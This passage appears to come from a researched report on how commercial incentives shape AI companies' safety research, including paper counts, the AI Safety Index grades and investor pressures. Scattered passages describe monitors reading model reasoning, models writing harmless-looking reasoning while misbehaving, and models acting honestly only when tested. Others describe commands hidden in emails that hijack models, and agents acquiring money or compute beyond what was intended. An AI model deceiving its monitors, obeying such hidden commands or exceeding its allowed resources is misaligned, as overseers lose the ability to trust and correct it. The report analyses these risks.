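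The largest category, with 39% of the papers, was better ways to train models on human feedback. This fits the table, because such training makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful, which customers notice quickly. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the versions they could use soon. More speculative versions, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, would take years to become useful.

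Only 4% of the papers were about making AI honest. But another 24% were about interpretability, which means using a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Good interpretability tools could reveal deception, so these papers are evidence against the prediction that honesty toward overseers gets little investment.

Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than commercial incentives do. Such papers also help a company recruit researchers. Interpretability research is safe to publish, but publishing research on resisting attacks can help attackers, so that research may have taken a larger share of the work than its 13% share of the papers.

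Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would continue to neglect certain subjects, including "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can test safeguards on them. That prediction has not held up well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI now mentor outside researchers on the subject.

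Companies have also started working on how to control a model they don't trust, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable models now reviews everything its internal coding agents do, including their reasoning. A likely reason for the change is that developers now depend on agents that could damage the developers' own systems.

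### Research on everyday harms

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did a broader count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 papers on generative AI for words connected with particular harms and uses. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

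In the search, only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The table gives some of the results as rates so that readers can compare companies with universities.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
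| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on behavior, including flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. This is consistent with the first table, since a wrong answer hurts the customer, while misinformation mostly hurts the people who read what the customer posts. Strauss and colleagues also found noticeable work on privacy and security at Google DeepMind, which they attribute to its commercial interest in secure cloud services. Research on bias came mainly from universities, which is also consistent with the table, since a job applicant whom a biased model rejects is rarely the model's customer.

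The figures for medicine and finance fit less well, because hospitals and banks would pay for dependable answers. But only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, so these rows are weak evidence about safety work. The search also relied on words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI research, only 16% of which concerned safety or reliability.

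None of the papers on behavior covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Since then, families have sued over suicides, and OpenAI has begun testing its models for emotional reliance and self-harm before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that these tests use simulated users whose messages change in response to the model, because some problems appear only in long conversations. It has also offered $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications.

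The timing supports the prediction that investment in protecting children rises after lawsuits, though regulators and the press were also pressing OpenAI. A lawsuit against one company can also help plaintiffs sue another. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October used a template from New Mexico's case against Meta.

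### What paper counts miss

Paper counts can be misleading because they miss some safety work. The Future of Life Institute found no papers on extreme risks by the Chinese developer Z.ai between January 2023 and May 2026. Yet Z.ai reported that more than ten technical staff work on the safety of its current products, for example by blocking attempts to get around its safeguards. The Institute's count also leaves out papers on hallucinations, although avoiding them is one of the properties customers want most.

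Publication counts can misstate how much of a lab's research is about safety. Finke's *how much of ai labs research is safety* used a language model to classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as safety research or not, based on their titles. It found that the safety share of Anthropic's posts fell over time. But a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. Another objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety looks like a larger share of their research than it is.

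Staffing figures would be more useful, but few exist. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number.

Financial figures don't list safety spending separately either. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic, Minimax and Z.ai and divides their costs into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs. A safety team's salaries and experiments would fall into several categories.

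Company grants to outside researchers are easier to find. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, and Google DeepMind's safety fund distributes $5–15 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it spends $7.5 million in less than two hours. Grants are probably a small part of what developers spend on safety, so this comparison shows only that outside researchers work on a much smaller scale.

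Promises about spending are also hard to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team doing this research the next year, and Fortune then reported that the team had never received that much.

### Work that customers don't ask for

Developers do more to stop their models from helping with weapons than the first table predicts. Safety evaluations, which include tests for dangerous abilities, made up 11% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found. Several developers have also added safeguards against biological weapons, whether from conviction or from fear of regulation. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may also prefer to design such tests themselves so that they can shape them to their own benefit.

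Developers vary widely in how much effort they put into safety properties that customers don't demand. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the safeguards of four leading models against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Two withstood the attacks, while the other two were cheap to break. Expensive tests are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models they examined. These trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing those who use it with those who don't.

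Honesty toward overseers depends even more on the developer's own motives. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-sounding reasoning and misbehave anyway. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models in this way. It corrected the training and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Customers were unlikely to discover the mistake, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about it.

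Testing for honesty is also becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave honestly only when it is being tested.

Developers have also retreated from promises that no customer asked for. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened earlier promises to pause development. Meta's framework used to require the company to stop if a model reached the most dangerous level, but now has it "develop with mitigations".

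### How the AI Safety Index compares companies

For the Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the experts' grades for each area, and averaged those six grades to get each company's overall grade.

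| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Papers on extreme risks, January 2023 – May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | 4 |
| xAI | F | D | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | 0 |

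"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Experts graded the leading companies much lower on this than on sharing information. Publishing a document takes little effort, and anyone can see whether a company has done it. But a company could spend heavily on existential safety and still get a low grade, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems and the experts graded against an absolute standard.

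The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company is doing something badly or just not disclosing it. Its grades also partly reward cooperation with the Institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call, which the Institute organized, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Good grades also don't guarantee safe products. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how individual models perform in use. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, faces questions about whether the US military used its technology in an attack on an Iranian girls' school. Its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. The experts criticized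 Anthropic's military work but still gave it the highest grade for current harms, a B−. That grade also reflects its results on standard safety tests.

Still, companies seem to differ in more than their paperwork. A newer tracker that tests how models behave as agents also found large differences, with open-weight models doing worst (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). One possible reason is that developers can't charge everyone who uses such models, so they earn less from making them safer.

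### When one customer's demands protect others

Safety work for paying customers can also protect people who pay nothing. If banks persuade a developer to train its model to ignore commands hidden in emails, a charity that uses the same model benefits too.

The benefit of shared training depends on how similar customers' uses are. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, *n* training examples from the developer are worth about (*n* + 1)^*ρ* examples that a customer collects for its own product, where *ρ* is below 1 because the developer's examples are less relevant. If *ρ* is 0.5, then 9,999 shared examples are worth 100 of the customer's own. Ten customers could get the same protection much more cheaply by collecting 100 examples each, or 1,000 in total. But 1,000 customers would have to collect 100,000 between them, so shared training would cost a tenth as much. Shared training is therefore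 best suited to problems that many customers have.

The benefit spreads only if the protection is part of the model itself. Strauss and colleagues note that safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when another company connects to the model directly. For instance, ChatGPT's age prediction does not protect a child who talks to another company's toy, even if the toy runs on the same model.

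Tests written for one use also poorly predict how a model will handle deliberate attacks. Strauss and colleagues explain that researchers build most tests around known failures, and that a new model's training data may have included the test questions. Suppose there are 20 ways to hide a command in an email, and the banks' tests cover 18 of them. After training, attacks of those 18 kinds succeed 0.1% of the time, while the other two kinds succeed half the time. If attackers chose at random, about 5% of attacks would succeed. But attackers share what works, so the true rate could approach 50%, even though the model passes almost every test.

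Improving one safety property can make another worse. A reviewer for the Index argued that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, happened because alignment was arguably "working 'too well'". Training a model to do what users want also makes it more willing to flatter a vulnerable person or help a criminal, unless the developer separately trains it not to.

### What investors want

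Investors have a commercial reason to fund dependable agents. Suppose an agent processes an insurance claim in 20 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 82% of claims without a mistake, so a person still has to check them all. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 98% without a mistake, and the insurer might check only the largest claims. The agent then replaces much more paid work, and its developer can charge more. Delaney and colleagues likewise expected robustness work to be important for selling AI in high-stakes settings.

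Some of the money investors spend on reliability also protects outsiders, because an agent that follows instructions closely is less likely to access other people's computer systems without permission. But a reliable agent will also follow a criminal's instructions, so wanting reliability doesn't give investors a reason to fund work on making agents refuse harmful requests.

Investors may even resist safeguards that limit what an agent can do. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an AI system managing a supply chain, where it has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently. Researchers worry that the same tendencies could lead a more advanced system to acquire money or computing power that nobody meant it to have. A developer could reduce that risk by making the agent less persistent or requiring it to ask permission more often. Customers would notice if these limits made deliveries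 late, but they wouldn't see the accident that the limits prevented.
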